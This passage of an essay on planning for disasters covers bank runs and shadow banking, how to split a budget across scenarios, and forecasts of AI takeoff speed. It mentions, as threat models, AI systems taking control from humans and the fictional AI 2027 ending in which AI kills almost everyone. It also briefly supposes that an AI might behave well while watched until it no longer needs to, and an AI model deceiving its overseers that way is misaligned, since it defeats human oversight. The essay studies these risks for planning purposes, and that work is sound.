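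The United States strengthened central-bank lending and introduced deposit insurance after the bank failures of the Great Depression. *Securitized banking and the run on repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2012) credits these measures with largely ending traditional bank runs there. But in 2007 the insurance generally covered only $100,000 per depositor at each bank, so a company with $50 million in one account was insured for 0.2 per cent of it. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, normally lent only to institutions that took deposits.

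Partial insurance also leaves small savers with a reason to run. In September 2007, Britain's deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90 per cent of the next £33,000. That month, savers queued outside branches of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that was struggling to borrow from other institutions.

### Banking without the protection

*Shadow banking* is borrowing for short periods and lending for long ones outside ordinary banks. Much of its cash came from money-market funds, which take money from households and companies and try to keep each share worth $1. These shares feel like bank deposits but have no deposit insurance.

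Some of these funds bought asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt sold by separate companies called conduits. A bank or other sponsor set up each conduit to buy loans or bonds with the money it raised. More than half of the paper issued each day fell due within four days, so conduits constantly had to find new buyers. Sponsoring banks often promised to lend to their conduits if the paper did not sell.

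Money-market funds also lent through repurchase agreements, or *repos*. In a repo, an investor buys a bond from a securities dealer, who promises to buy it back, often the next day, for slightly more. This is in effect a loan with the bond as collateral. If the dealer fails, the investor can sell the bond without waiting for a bankruptcy court. The investor usually lends less than the bond is worth. The difference, as a percentage of the bond's value, is called the *haircut*.

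With a haircut of 2 per cent, a dealer can borrow $98 against $100 of bonds. If the lender raises the haircut to 20 per cent when the loan comes up for renewal, the dealer can borrow only $80 and has to find the other $18, much as a bank has to find cash when a depositor withdraws money. A dealer with only its original $2 can keep just $10 of bonds and must sell the other $90. When many dealers sell at once, prices fall, and lenders have reason to raise haircuts again.

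### The runs of 2007 and 2008

The trouble began with subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records. Lenders had packaged many of them into bonds, and outsiders could not easily tell which conduits held the bad ones. Asset-backed commercial paper outstanding in the United States fell by $190 billion, almost 20 per cent, in August 2007, and by another $160 billion by the end of the year.

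Covitz and colleagues counted a conduit as being in a run if at least a tenth of its paper fell due in a week and it sold no new paper. They counted the run as over when the conduit sold paper again. About 30 per cent of conduits were in a run within weeks, and nearly 40 per cent at the end of the year. Few conduits resumed selling paper once a run began. Conduits that appeared more exposed to subprime mortgages were more likely to suffer a run, but in the first weeks investors also abandoned conduits without obvious problems.

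Comparing two kinds of conduit gives some idea of how much a guarantee helped. Structured investment vehicles and securities-arbitrage conduits both had roughly a quarter of their assets in highly rated mortgage bonds. Banks typically promised full backup lending to the arbitrage conduits but not to the structured investment vehicles, and investors ran only on the latter. This pattern fits Diamond and Dybvig's model, though the two kinds of conduit also differed in other ways.

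Gorton and Metrick found the same panic in repo, using haircuts from trades between dealers:

| Collateral | Average haircut, first half of 2007 | Second half of 2007 | 2008 and January 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly rated company bonds | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Bonds backed by car, credit-card and student loans | 0% | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| Highly rated mortgage bonds | 0% | 1.8% | 17.1% |
| Highly rated bonds backed by other bonds | 0% | 8.3% | 53.5% |
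| Subprime bonds and others without a price | 0% | 7.7% | 68.0% |
| Average of nine types | 0% | 3.9% | 27.2% |

The average peaked at nearly 50 per cent in late 2008. The rise for bonds backed by car and credit-card loans is notable because those loans had no direct connection to housing. Gorton and Metrick found that the prices of such bonds moved much more closely with a measure of banks' fear of lending to each other than with the subprime market. They describe this only as a correlation.

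If repo was a $10 trillion market, they point out, an average haircut of 20 per cent would leave borrowers $2 trillion short. This is a useful illustration but a poor estimate, because their average counts each of the nine types of collateral equally and leaves out US government bonds, which were very commonly used. Nobody knew how much borrowing each type supported.

### How large the repo run was

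In *Sizing Up Repo*, Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014) looked at amounts instead of haircuts, asking who had provided short-term money for the $5.2 trillion of American asset-backed bonds without a government guarantee. Their figures cover money-market funds and securities lenders (institutions that lend out shares and bonds and invest the cash they receive as collateral).

| Source of short-term money | Amount in mid-2007 | Fall by mid-2009 |
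|---|---|---|
| Asset-backed commercial paper | $1,173 billion | $662 billion |
| Bonds that the two groups held directly | $745 billion | About $560 billion |
| Repo loans from the two groups | $196 billion | $182 billion |

Repo lending against these bonds nearly vanished, but it had been small to begin with. The lost funding had gone mainly to a few firms, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup, so losing it could have done more damage than its size suggests. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that commercial paper mattered more to the collapse of shadow banking as a whole.

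The two groups lent mostly through tri-party repo, in which a clearing bank holds the collateral. *Repo Runs* (Copeland, Martin and Walker, 2011) found no general run in this market. From July 2008 on, the typical margin (a measure similar to the haircut) on the riskiest collateral rose only from 5 to 7 per cent. But Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, abruptly lost its tri-party funding in the days before it went bankrupt in September 2008. Lenders seem to have kept their terms steady until they stopped lending to a firm altogether, so a regulator watching haircuts would have had little warning.

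Gorton, Metrick and Ross (2020) replied in *Who Ran on Repo?* that these studies had examined the wrong part of the repo market. They estimate that net repo lending to American banks and dealers fell by $914 billion between mid-2007 and early 2009. Lending by money-market funds rose from $435 billion to $578 billion, while lending by foreigners fell from $519 billion to $53 billion. The largest fall, from $632 billion to $63 billion, was in the official accounts' "statistical discrepancy", the gap between what borrowers reported owing and what known lenders reported lending. Gorton and colleagues think much of this money came from hedge funds and other investors that did not have to report their lending.

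Even so, some of the fall in repo lending had causes other than lenders fleeing risk. Copeland and Martin (2021), in *Repo Over the Financial Crisis*, used fuller data and found that repo against US government bonds fell by $472 billion in the second half of 2008, compared with $328 billion for all other collateral. Lenders had little reason to flee government bonds, the safest collateral. Copeland and Martin found that much of the fall came from dealers cutting back on trading these bonds for clients, and that riskier dealers did not lose more business than safer ones.

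The runs on commercial paper and on repo backed by risky bonds are therefore well established. The total size of the repo run remains uncertain, partly because regulators could not see many of the lenders. This also weakened the preparations, since nobody could have planned sensibly for the withdrawal of about $570 billion by lenders they could not identify.

### The Reserve Primary Fund

Money-market funds had already narrowly escaped trouble in 2007, when at least 44 of them received support from the companies that ran them. Investors leaving other short-term markets then treated the funds as a refuge.

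The Reserve Primary Fund held about $785 million of Lehman's debt, just over 1 per cent of its assets. On 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the fund's shares fell below $1. Investors in similar funds now had the same reason to hurry as the depositors in the invented bank, because those who left first could still collect a full dollar a share and leave any losses to the rest.

Within days the US Treasury guaranteed existing balances in participating money-market funds, and the Fed lent to banks that bought commercial paper from the funds. In October the government raised the deposit-insurance limit to $250,000 and guaranteed new bank debt. The Fed had already begun lending to securities dealers in March, after the near-failure of the investment bank Bear Stearns. These measures applied Depression-era remedies to new borrowers and lenders. They worked well in this new setting,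 but the government had to improvise the coverage during the panic.

### Whether the safeguards failed or moved the risk

According to Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness*, Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Fed, said in August 2009 that deposit insurance had made runs by retail depositors largely obsolete. The financial crisis mostly supports him, and commercial banks' balance sheets even grew during it. Exceptions included Washington Mutual, a savings bank that lost $16.7 billion of deposits in ten days in September 2008.

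The safeguards worked where they applied. Whether they also pushed risk elsewhere is harder to determine, and the answer differs between conduits and repo.

Conduits are the clearer case of displacement. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with their owners' capital, which banks find expensive. From 2004, American rules required only about a tenth as much capital for a short-term promise to support a conduit as for holding the same assets directly. A bank could move assets to a conduit, keep much of the risk, and hold far less capital. Krishnamurthy and colleagues think the large role of regulated banks in commercial paper strengthens the case that avoiding regulation drove the growth of shadow banking. The timing also fits, since the market nearly doubled between 2004 and 2007.

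But conduits sponsored by firms other than banks grew even faster in those years. Mortgage lenders and asset managers had no bank capital rules to escape, so they must have had another reason to set up conduits. One possible reason is the growing demand for safe places to put large sums. American industrial firms held 10.5 per cent of their assets in cash in 1980 and 23.2 per cent in 2006. Pension funds and other institutions also had more money to invest. Gorton and Metrick argue that the world did not have enough top-rated debt to meet this demand, so the banking system began to create more.

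Demand seems the better explanation for repo. Deposit insurance had never covered sums as large as $50 million, so a treasurer with that much cash wanted collateral instead. Other rules did push some money into repo. In the early 1970s, regulations required banks to hold time deposits for at least 30 days, so state and local governments with cash to spare for a shorter period turned to repo. Repo's exemption from bankruptcy proceedings also helped the market grow, but that was a legal privilege rather than a restriction lenders were escaping.

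Stricter capital rules that applied only to banks would have given them more reason to use conduits. Requiring banks to hold the same capital for a conduit they guaranteed as for assets on their own books would have removed that incentive, but neither change would have given the treasurer a safe place to keep $50 million.

The risk that lenders moved outside the bank-run safeguards did not stay there, though lenders were not trying to defeat the regulators the way the German army was trying to defeat the French in 1940. Backup credit lines had become a standard safeguard after 1970, when a default by the Penn Central railway set off a run on ordinary commercial paper. In 2007 similar promises protected many conduits from runs, but they also helped spread the run to the insured banks, because investors began to worry about the banks behind them. The banks started hoarding cash and became reluctant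 to lend to each other.

### What the repairs did in March 2020

After 2008, American regulators made money-market funds hold more assets they could quickly turn into cash. From 2016, funds that lent to companies and banks could also charge investors a fee or suspend withdrawals if those assets fell below 30 per cent of the total. Regulators meant this to slow a run.

When Covid-19 frightened markets in March 2020, the rule that let money market funds suspend withdrawals if their weekly liquid assets fell below 30 per cent of total assets seems to have encouraged a run. Investors who saw a fund approaching the limit had a reason to leave before it suspended withdrawals, and funds nearer the limit had larger withdrawals. The Fed again lent to banks that bought the funds' assets. In 2023 regulators removed the link between the 30 per cent limit and suspensions.

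Investors in March 2020 also sold US government bonds faster than dealers could handle them, and the Fed bought about a trillion dollars' worth within weeks. Copeland and Martin suggest that the fall in government-bond repo in 2008 may have foreshadowed these problems. If so, the usual story of 2008, in which lenders fled bad collateral, drew attention away from a weakness in the market for good collateral.

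### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed in March 2023, was an ordinary regulated bank, and its depositors ran in the traditional way. It served technology companies and their investors, and about 94 per cent of its deposits were above the insurance limit or otherwise uninsured. It had put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value, and by the end of the year SVB's unrealised losses were nearly as large as its capital.

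On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and asked for another $100 billion for the following morning. Regulators closed the bank before that money went out. Washington Mutual was a larger bank, but its run had been slower and smaller. SVB's run was easier partly because of phones and online banking, and partly because its customers knew each other, often took advice from the same investors, and had millions of dollars to lose.

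This speed undermines the plan for central-bank lending. SVB owned plenty of bonds that the Fed would have accepted as collateral, but it had not arranged to pledge enough of them in time. The liquidity rule for the largest banks, which did not apply to SVB, typically assumes that non-financial companies withdraw 40 per cent of their uninsured deposits over 30 days, excluding accounts they need for daily operations. SVB's customers tried to withdraw about 85 per cent of all its deposits in two days.

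Supervisors' scenarios were also wrong for SVB. The Fed's stress tests estimate whether large banks would have enough capital to survive a severe recession. In the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023, interest rates fell or stayed near zero, as they had in 2008 and 2020. Lower rates raise the value of bonds like SVB's, so the test would have made the bonds look like a strength when they were the bank's main weakness.

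This mismatch can't explain SVB's failure, because SVB never took the test. Congress relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018, and under the Fed's 2019 regulations SVB's first supervisory stress test was due in 2024. A test with rising rates might have revealed the losses if it had counted them, but it would still have tested the bank's capital rather than how quickly depositors could leave.

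SVB also ran its own liquidity tests and repeatedly failed them, according to the Fed's April 2023 review of its supervision of the bank. When the bank's model showed too much interest-rate risk, managers changed the model's assumptions. The review criticised supervisors for acting too slowly on problems they had found. The bank failed mainly because managers and supervisors did too little about a danger they could already see, so better scenarios might not have helped.

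On 12 March the government promised to protect all of SVB's depositors, including the uninsured, and the Fed offered other banks loans against the full face value of their bonds. This stopped the immediate panic but also gave large depositors reason to expect a rescue. In *Why Do Bank Runs Happen?*, Athreya warns that insuring more and more deposits adds to the regulatory burden and encourages banks to take risks.

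### The argument over non-banks since 2025

Non-banks hold about half of the world's financial assets by the Financial Stability Board's broad measure, but that measure includes pension funds and insurers, whose customers mostly cannot withdraw on demand. The recent debate is largely about private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies. It intensified after September 2025, when First Brands, an American car-parts maker, and Tricolor, a lender to car buyers, went bankrupt amid allegations of fraud. Both had borrowed from banks and non-banks.

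Defenders of private credit argue, with good reason, that most of its funds cannot suffer a run like that on a conduit because they lock up investors' money for years. The argument is weaker for newer funds that let individuals withdraw every few months, usually up to a limit, because investors who expect withdrawals to reach the limit have a reason to request their money early. Banks also lend to private-credit funds, much as they once backed conduits, so the funds' losses could reach banks even without a run. In December 2025 the Bank of England began an exercise to find out how banks and private-market funds would affect each other in a severe downturn.

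Stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them for a dollar, look more like the money-market funds of 2008. When SVB failed, the issuer of USDC, one of the largest stablecoins, had $3.3 billion deposited there, and the token briefly traded below 90 cents. It recovered once the government protected SVB's depositors. In July 2025 the United States passed the GENIUS Act, which requires issuers to back their tokens with cash, short-term government debt and similar assets. That should make losses less likely, but holders still have no deposit insurance. If many redeem at once, issuers may have to sell government debt into the market that seized up in March 2020.

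## When betting on one scenario is reasonable

Gamelin's original bet on Belgium was defensible, and so was Britain's choice of influenza as its main pandemic scenario, although a different disaster came each time. The general argument for such bets is that planners have limited money, staff and attention, and spreading them thinly over every scenario achieves little, since a half-built levee doesn't stop a flood. Some scenarios are also more likely than others, and preparation helps more in some. Planners should therefore pick the scenario where preparation will probably do the most good and prepare for it properly.

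All of these claims are often true, but how far they justify concentration depends on numbers that planners seldom write down.

### Splitting a budget between two scenarios

Suppose a ministry has £100 million to prepare for two disasters, and exactly one of them will happen. Disaster A has a 70 per cent chance and disaster B has a 30 per cent chance. Preparation for one is useless in the other. The benefit is the square root of the amount spent in millions, so £25 million buys a benefit of 5 and £100 million buys 10. If the ministry spends *x* on A, its expected benefit is

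0.7√*x* + 0.3√(100 − *x*)

At the best split, moving a pound either way gains nothing. This happens when *x* / (100 − *x*) = (0.7 / 0.3)², so the ministry should spend about £84 million on A and £16 million on B.

| Spending on A and B (£ million) | Benefit if A happens | Benefit if B happens | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 84 and 16 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| 70 and 30 | 8.4 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
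| 50 and 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The ministry should give A a larger share of the money than its probability, but not all of it. Spending £16 million on B reduces the benefit by only 0.8 if A happens and increases it by 3.9 if B happens.

This result depends heavily on the square root, which makes the first few million pounds the most productive. If benefits rise in proportion to spending, or faster, the ministry should put everything into A. It should also leave B uncovered if spending on B does no good until the ministry has built laboratories, and those laboratories cost more than about £15.5 million. So the claim about thin coverage holds for levees and laboratories, but not for measures whose first steps are cheap and useful, such as working through another scenario on paper.

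How much preparation helps against each disaster matters as much as how likely the disaster is. If the same spending does twice as much good against B, the best share of spending for A drops from 84 to 58 per cent. Planners can misjudge this too, as British officials probably did when they assumed that nobody could stop influenza from spreading.

Preparations for one disaster may also help in the other, which can raise or lower A's share of the budget. If half the value of the preparations for A carries over to B, and the benefits add up, A's share rises to 89 per cent. It rises further if those preparations duplicate what the ministry would have bought for B. But if half the value of the preparations for B carries over to A, A's share falls to 54 per cent. The ministry might then spend nearly half its budget on preparations designed for the less likely disaster, because they also help in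 the likelier one. It would have to guess how much value carries over, since there is little evidence on this.

### When the 70 per cent is a guess

Suppose the ministry doubts its 70 per cent estimate and thinks the true chance of A is equally likely to be 50 or 90 per cent. The average is still 70, so if the ministry has to spend everything now and wants the highest expected benefit, 84 to 16 is still the best split. The doubt matters if the ministry can learn more before it spends. If it could find out which figure was right, its expected benefit would rise from 7.6 to about 8.1, which may justify holding some money back.

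The doubt also matters if the average is wrong. If A's chance is really 30 per cent, the 84–16 split yields 28 per cent less than the best split, and betting everything on A yields 61 per cent less.

One way to avoid relying on probabilities is to look at regret instead. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term planning, define it as

regret(*j*, *f*) = max performance(*j′*, *f*) − performance(*j*, *f*)

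Here *j* is the chosen strategy, *f* is the future that occurs, and the maximum is over all available strategies *j′*. Regret is how much better the planners would have done with perfect foresight. With the 84–16 split, the ministry's regret is 0.8 if A happens and 6.1 if B happens. Under the minimax regret rule, which comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, planners choose the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. In this case that is the 50–50 split, which has a regret of 2.9 whether A or B happens.

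The rule ignores how likely each disaster is, which is useful only when nobody knows the probabilities. If A had a 99 per cent chance, a planner following the rule would still split spending evenly, for an expected benefit of 7.1 instead of the 9.9 from spending everything on A. According to Lempert and colleagues, Savage meant the rule for people who are vague about the probabilities but sure that, under some strategies, even the largest loss would seem acceptably small. Planners for a severe pandemic can't be sure that such a strategy exists.

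Lempert and colleagues prefer a "robust" strategy, one that has small regret across a wide range of futures, as judged by people with different values. They use a computer to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios and search for those in which a proposed strategy does badly. Analysts then revise the strategy, search again, and tell the decision makers where it still fails. Analysts who do use probabilities should ask how different those probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion.

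The ministry doesn't need to defend a chance of exactly 70 per cent for A, because the 84–16 split beats an even split if the chance is above about 60 per cent and beats betting everything on A if it is below about 83 per cent. If the ministry is unsure that the chance falls in that range, it could choose a 70–30 split, which gives up under 2 per cent of the expected benefit and cuts the largest regret from 6.1 to 4.5.

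Robust planning still depends on which futures the analysts include. A computer searching only the scenarios in Britain's risk assessments would not have found a coronavirus pandemic. Lempert and colleagues recognise this weakness and advise analysts to include doubtful futures at first and remove the implausible ones later. But deciding which futures are implausible means judging how likely they are, so analysts still rely on probabilities, in a cruder form.

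They also accept that robustness doesn't suit everyone. An entrepreneur willing to risk a lot to become very rich may reasonably focus on the few scenarios where huge gains are possible, but most governments have more to lose.

### Planning for the worlds where one has influence

Some people who work on AI risk argue for concentrating on a scenario they don't consider the most likely, because they could make the most difference there. This reasoning is sound, though limited. If a scenario has a 20 per cent chance, but a pound does five times as much good there as in the alternative, the square-root model gives the unlikely scenario 61 per cent of the budget.

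Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this reasoning to dates in a rough note, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). The note compares worlds in which AI can carry out all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The usual argument for planning around the earliest date is that few other people would have prepared by then and the risk of AI systems taking control from humans would be higher. But a later date gives people who work on AI risk more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem, though it also gives governments and others more time to act, which leaves less for any one group to contribute.

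The value of a future without a takeover also matters. Forethought estimates that it is 30 to 50 per cent higher with the 2035 date than with the 2027 one, mainly because an earlier date makes it more likely that a few people end up with most of the power. At the upper end of that estimate, an action in the 2027 world would have to cut the chance of takeover by more than 1.5 percentage points to do more good than a 1-point cut in the 2035 world.

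The note concludes that experienced researchers who can start now may have more influence in the 2027 scenario, while funders probably have more in the 2035 one, because new projects take time to absorb large sums. The figures are rough judgements, but the distinction is convincing and weakens the case for everyone planning for the same date. It also matters whether work planned for one date would be useful at another. In the forum discussion of *broad timelines*, one commenter expected work aimed at an early date to remain useful if AI took longer, but work aimed at a late date to be less useful if AI came early.

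Planners can easily fool themselves with this argument, because few people want to believe they have no influence. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish (2022) compares the risk of extinction from AI to a losing position in the card game Magic: The Gathering. A good player works out which cards could still win the game and plays as if one of them will turn up. Ladish warns against staking everything on one unlikely scheme, but thinks it is reasonable to work on something every successful plan would need, even if the other parts of the plan may never be achieved.

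Commenters on the essay pointed out that a card player knows what is in the deck, whereas nobody has a full list of the ways humanity might avoid disaster. Another objection was that people who keep assuming whatever their plans require end up planning for a fantasy world. A few such assumptions are enough, since three independent pieces of luck, each with a 30 per cent chance, all occur less than 3 per cent of the time. Planning for a world where one has influence is therefore reasonable only if the planner multiplies these chances together and still finds the work worth doing.

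### Nearcasting

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a method for AI planning that he called *nearcasting*, which means asking what people should do if AI powerful enough to transform the world arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. The name comes from "nowcasting", which includes estimating who would win an election held today.

Karnofsky imagined a company called Magma whose leaders have good reason to think they could build such an AI within about a year. They train it largely by rewarding behaviour that human judges approve of. Researchers still understand little of what happens inside AI models. Magma can delay a release by 6 to 24 months to make the system safer, and it doesn't expect a competitor to release a similar but less safe one in that time.

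Karnofsky did not present this scenario as his forecast, noting that a world like today's with transformative AI a year away implies a faster takeoff than he expected. He chose it partly because it is easy to picture and partly because of the influence argument. If transformative AI comes soon, the world will have changed little by then and people will have little time to react, so thinking done beforehand will be worth more. He also hoped people would learn from repeating the exercise and seeing how their advice changed.

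Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* illustrates how much depends on the assumption that the world has changed little. If human-level AI arrives in a world much like ours, preparing to automate safety research seems especially important, and preparation for many other changes can wait. If AI has already transformed the economy by then, it will be a much bigger political issue, and governments may be struggling to keep up with industry. A plan for Magma might work badly in that world.

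A more worrying problem is that many planners may prepare for the same scenario because it is convenient. Suppose ten organisations have £10 million each, and nine have spent theirs on disaster A from the ministry's example. The last £10 million would add 0.36 to the expected benefit if spent on A, but 0.95 if spent on B. An organisation that ignores what the others have done will still choose A, because A is more likely. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world matters even more for people's combined portfolio of work than for any individual's choice. If the organisations coordinate, they can cover both scenarios as a group while each specialises in one and avoids paying set-up costs for the other.

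The best argument for nearcasting is that a concrete case exposes problems that are easy to miss in a vague one. General Prételat's 1938 exercise replaced the vague belief that the Ardennes forest was hard to cross with a timetable for crossing it. Similarly, having to say how many months Magma can wait exposes what is missing from a plan such as "the company will slow down if its AI seems dangerous".

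Both points seem right. A concrete scenario is worth thinking through carefully, but its concreteness is a poor reason for everyone to spend their money on it. Because Karnofsky stated his assumptions, other planners can change one and work through the case again.

### Why detail is persuasive

A detailed scenario can also seem more probable than it is. The chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance of each, so adding a detail to a story can lower its probability but never raise it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge a story more likely when it has an added detail, a mistake they called the conjunction fallacy.

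In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known test, 142 students read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice. Asked which was more probable, 85 per cent chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some students may have taken the second to mean that Linda was not a feminist. But when the researchers changed it to say that she was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, 57 per cent of another group still rated the first as more likely.

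Their test closest to disaster planning involved 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events.

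Mentioning an invasion gave the analysts a plausible cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this higher figure raises their estimate for the whole story. Each analyst saw only one version, so the result does not show that any one of them was inconsistent. Mentioning the invasion may also have helped the second group by reminding them of a real danger that the first had overlooked. If so, part of the mistake was that the first group's estimate was too low.

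The same effect can make a long story about the future convincing. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance given the steps before it, the whole sequence has an 11 per cent chance. A scenario such as *AI 2027*, which follows AI development in detail over several years, is therefore very unlikely to come true exactly, even if each step is reasonable. The essay *Burdensome Details* recommends asking where each detail came from, for example why a story about an arms race names China.

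The opposite mistake is to underrate an outcome that can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. If a careful plan has 20 independent weak points, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will fail. Planners who judge the risk by imagining one way it could fail at a time will tend to be too confident, because each looks improbable.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability, but were misleading as the main way to estimate that probability. Detail is useful in an exercise, where participants need to know which hospital is full and who is answering the phone. It also helps planners notice when two parts of a plan depend on the same staff.

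Before spending money, though, planners should set aside the details of the scenario that the preparation doesn't depend on. A levee is useful when the river rises, whatever the night or the storm. Planners should therefore consider the chance of any flood the levee would stop, which is much higher than the chance of the specific flood in the exercise. It is much riskier to buy a preparation that works only if most of the scenario comes true.

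## Assuming how fast and in what way AI takes off

Holden Karnofsky gave his imaginary company Magma 6 to 24 months to make its AI safe. That time would help little if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a week. Plans can also rest on other assumptions about takeoff, which may be wrong even if the assumed speed is right.

Estimates of takeoff speed depend on which events the writer picks as its start and end. Takeoff can be smooth, meaning free of sudden jumps, and still be too fast for most parliaments to keep up with. For example, steady doubling every month produces about 4,000-fold growth in a year. Plans differ over what drives the growth. If AI improves mainly because companies buy more chips, officials can count the chips. If better software is enough, a company could go through takeoff on the chips it already owns. Plans also differ over whether one project pulls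 ahead or many advance together, and whether outsiders can see what is happening.

Some of these assumptions affect each other. A fast takeoff gives one project a better chance of getting far ahead, because it may improve its AI faster than rivals can copy the improvements. Smooth progress makes it more likely that weak systems will cause small accidents that alert people to the danger. It doesn't guarantee such warnings, because an AI that expects people to catch it misbehaving might behave well until it no longer has to.

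### The main positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on dangers from AI, expected a sudden jump by a single system. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008), he compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died out when each neutron led to an average of 0.9994 new ones, but doubled every two minutes when the average was 1.0006. Similarly, if an AI became slightly better at improving itself, each improvement might start to lead to more than one further improvement.

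Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the idea as a ratio:

rate of improvement = effort applied / resistance to improvement

Once an AI supplies most of the effort to improve itself, that effort grows as the AI becomes more capable. Progress then speeds up unless further improvements become harder just as quickly. Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive, and that one project could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

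Paul Christiano argued in "Takeoff speeds" (2018) that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly worse one. He expected the worse one to have large effects already, because many companies would be competing to use whatever works. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now takes more than twenty years to double, so his "slow" takeoff would still be faster than any growth in history. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model gave a similar result, with AI taking about three years to go from readily doing 20 per cent of cognitive work to doing all of it.

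Daniel Eth and Davidson (2025) then asked whether software alone could drive takeoff. Their answer depends on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and AI's research speed is proportional to its software quality, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

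| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 20 months |

Eth and Davidson judged from past software research that *r* could well be above 1. They thought the need for chips to run experiments and the time taken by training would probably slow an explosion but not prevent it.

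In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, turned this possibility into a detailed story, *AI 2027*. A fictional company uses each new AI to speed up its work on algorithms. That work goes 50 per cent faster in early 2026, about three times as fast by January 2027 and fifty times as fast that autumn. In the worse of the two endings, AI kills almost everyone by 2030.

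The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They distinguish between inventing a capability, building products with it, and getting organisations to use them. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and don't think faster AI research would remove the limits on how quickly it spreads.

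### What each position does to preparations

| Preparation | Sudden local jump | Fast but continuous growth | Software-driven explosion | Slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that tighten after a warning | Lose value: a warning may never come, or may leave no time | Gain: weaker systems probably cause smaller accidents first | Lose, unless officials can see inside the company | Gain: each accident teaches regulators what to fix |
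| Emergency powers | Lose: officials would have to use them before the jump | Gain: events may outrun ordinary lawmaking | Gain, if officials get internal data and can act within weeks | Lose: ordinary law has time to work, and governments can abuse the powers |
| Safety research done by AI | Loses: no long period with AI that is both useful and weak enough to trust | Gains: each generation can help to check the next | Gains most, but only if companies give it enough chips early | Loses some: human researchers have time to do more themselves |
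| Legislation | Helps only if already in force | Gains if legislators pass it early and can update it | Helps if already in force and covering models that companies use only internally | Gains: legislators can proceed industry by industry |
| Help for displaced workers | Loses: the danger comes before most job losses | Gains: AI replaces much work before takeoff ends | Loses at first: research changes before most other jobs do | Gains: AI changes work over decades |

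A software explosion inside AI companies could coincide with slow diffusion, which is mostly about change outside them. Officials who watched only employment and economic output might then see little sign of the explosion until very late. Christiano's test has the same weakness because it depends on world output.

The speed of AI progress can also change how burdensome a preparation is. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a law making developers wait before using a new model to build the next one. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he wants them to wait 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic itself will wait 14. If faster research brings new models twice as often, a 90-day wait takes up twice the share of the time between them. The wait becomes more useful as a check, but companies also have more reason to lobby against it.

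### What time horizons measure

The best-known evidence on speed comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and measures or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, β describes how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

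In January, METR (2026) reported that the longest horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by less than 4 in a year and the second by about 17. The choice of tasks affects the second rate, because METR's previous set gave a doubling time of 109 days for the same period.

The tasks soon became too easy. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. When a model completes nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate precisely the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January Cotra had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end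 of the year, and within two months she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

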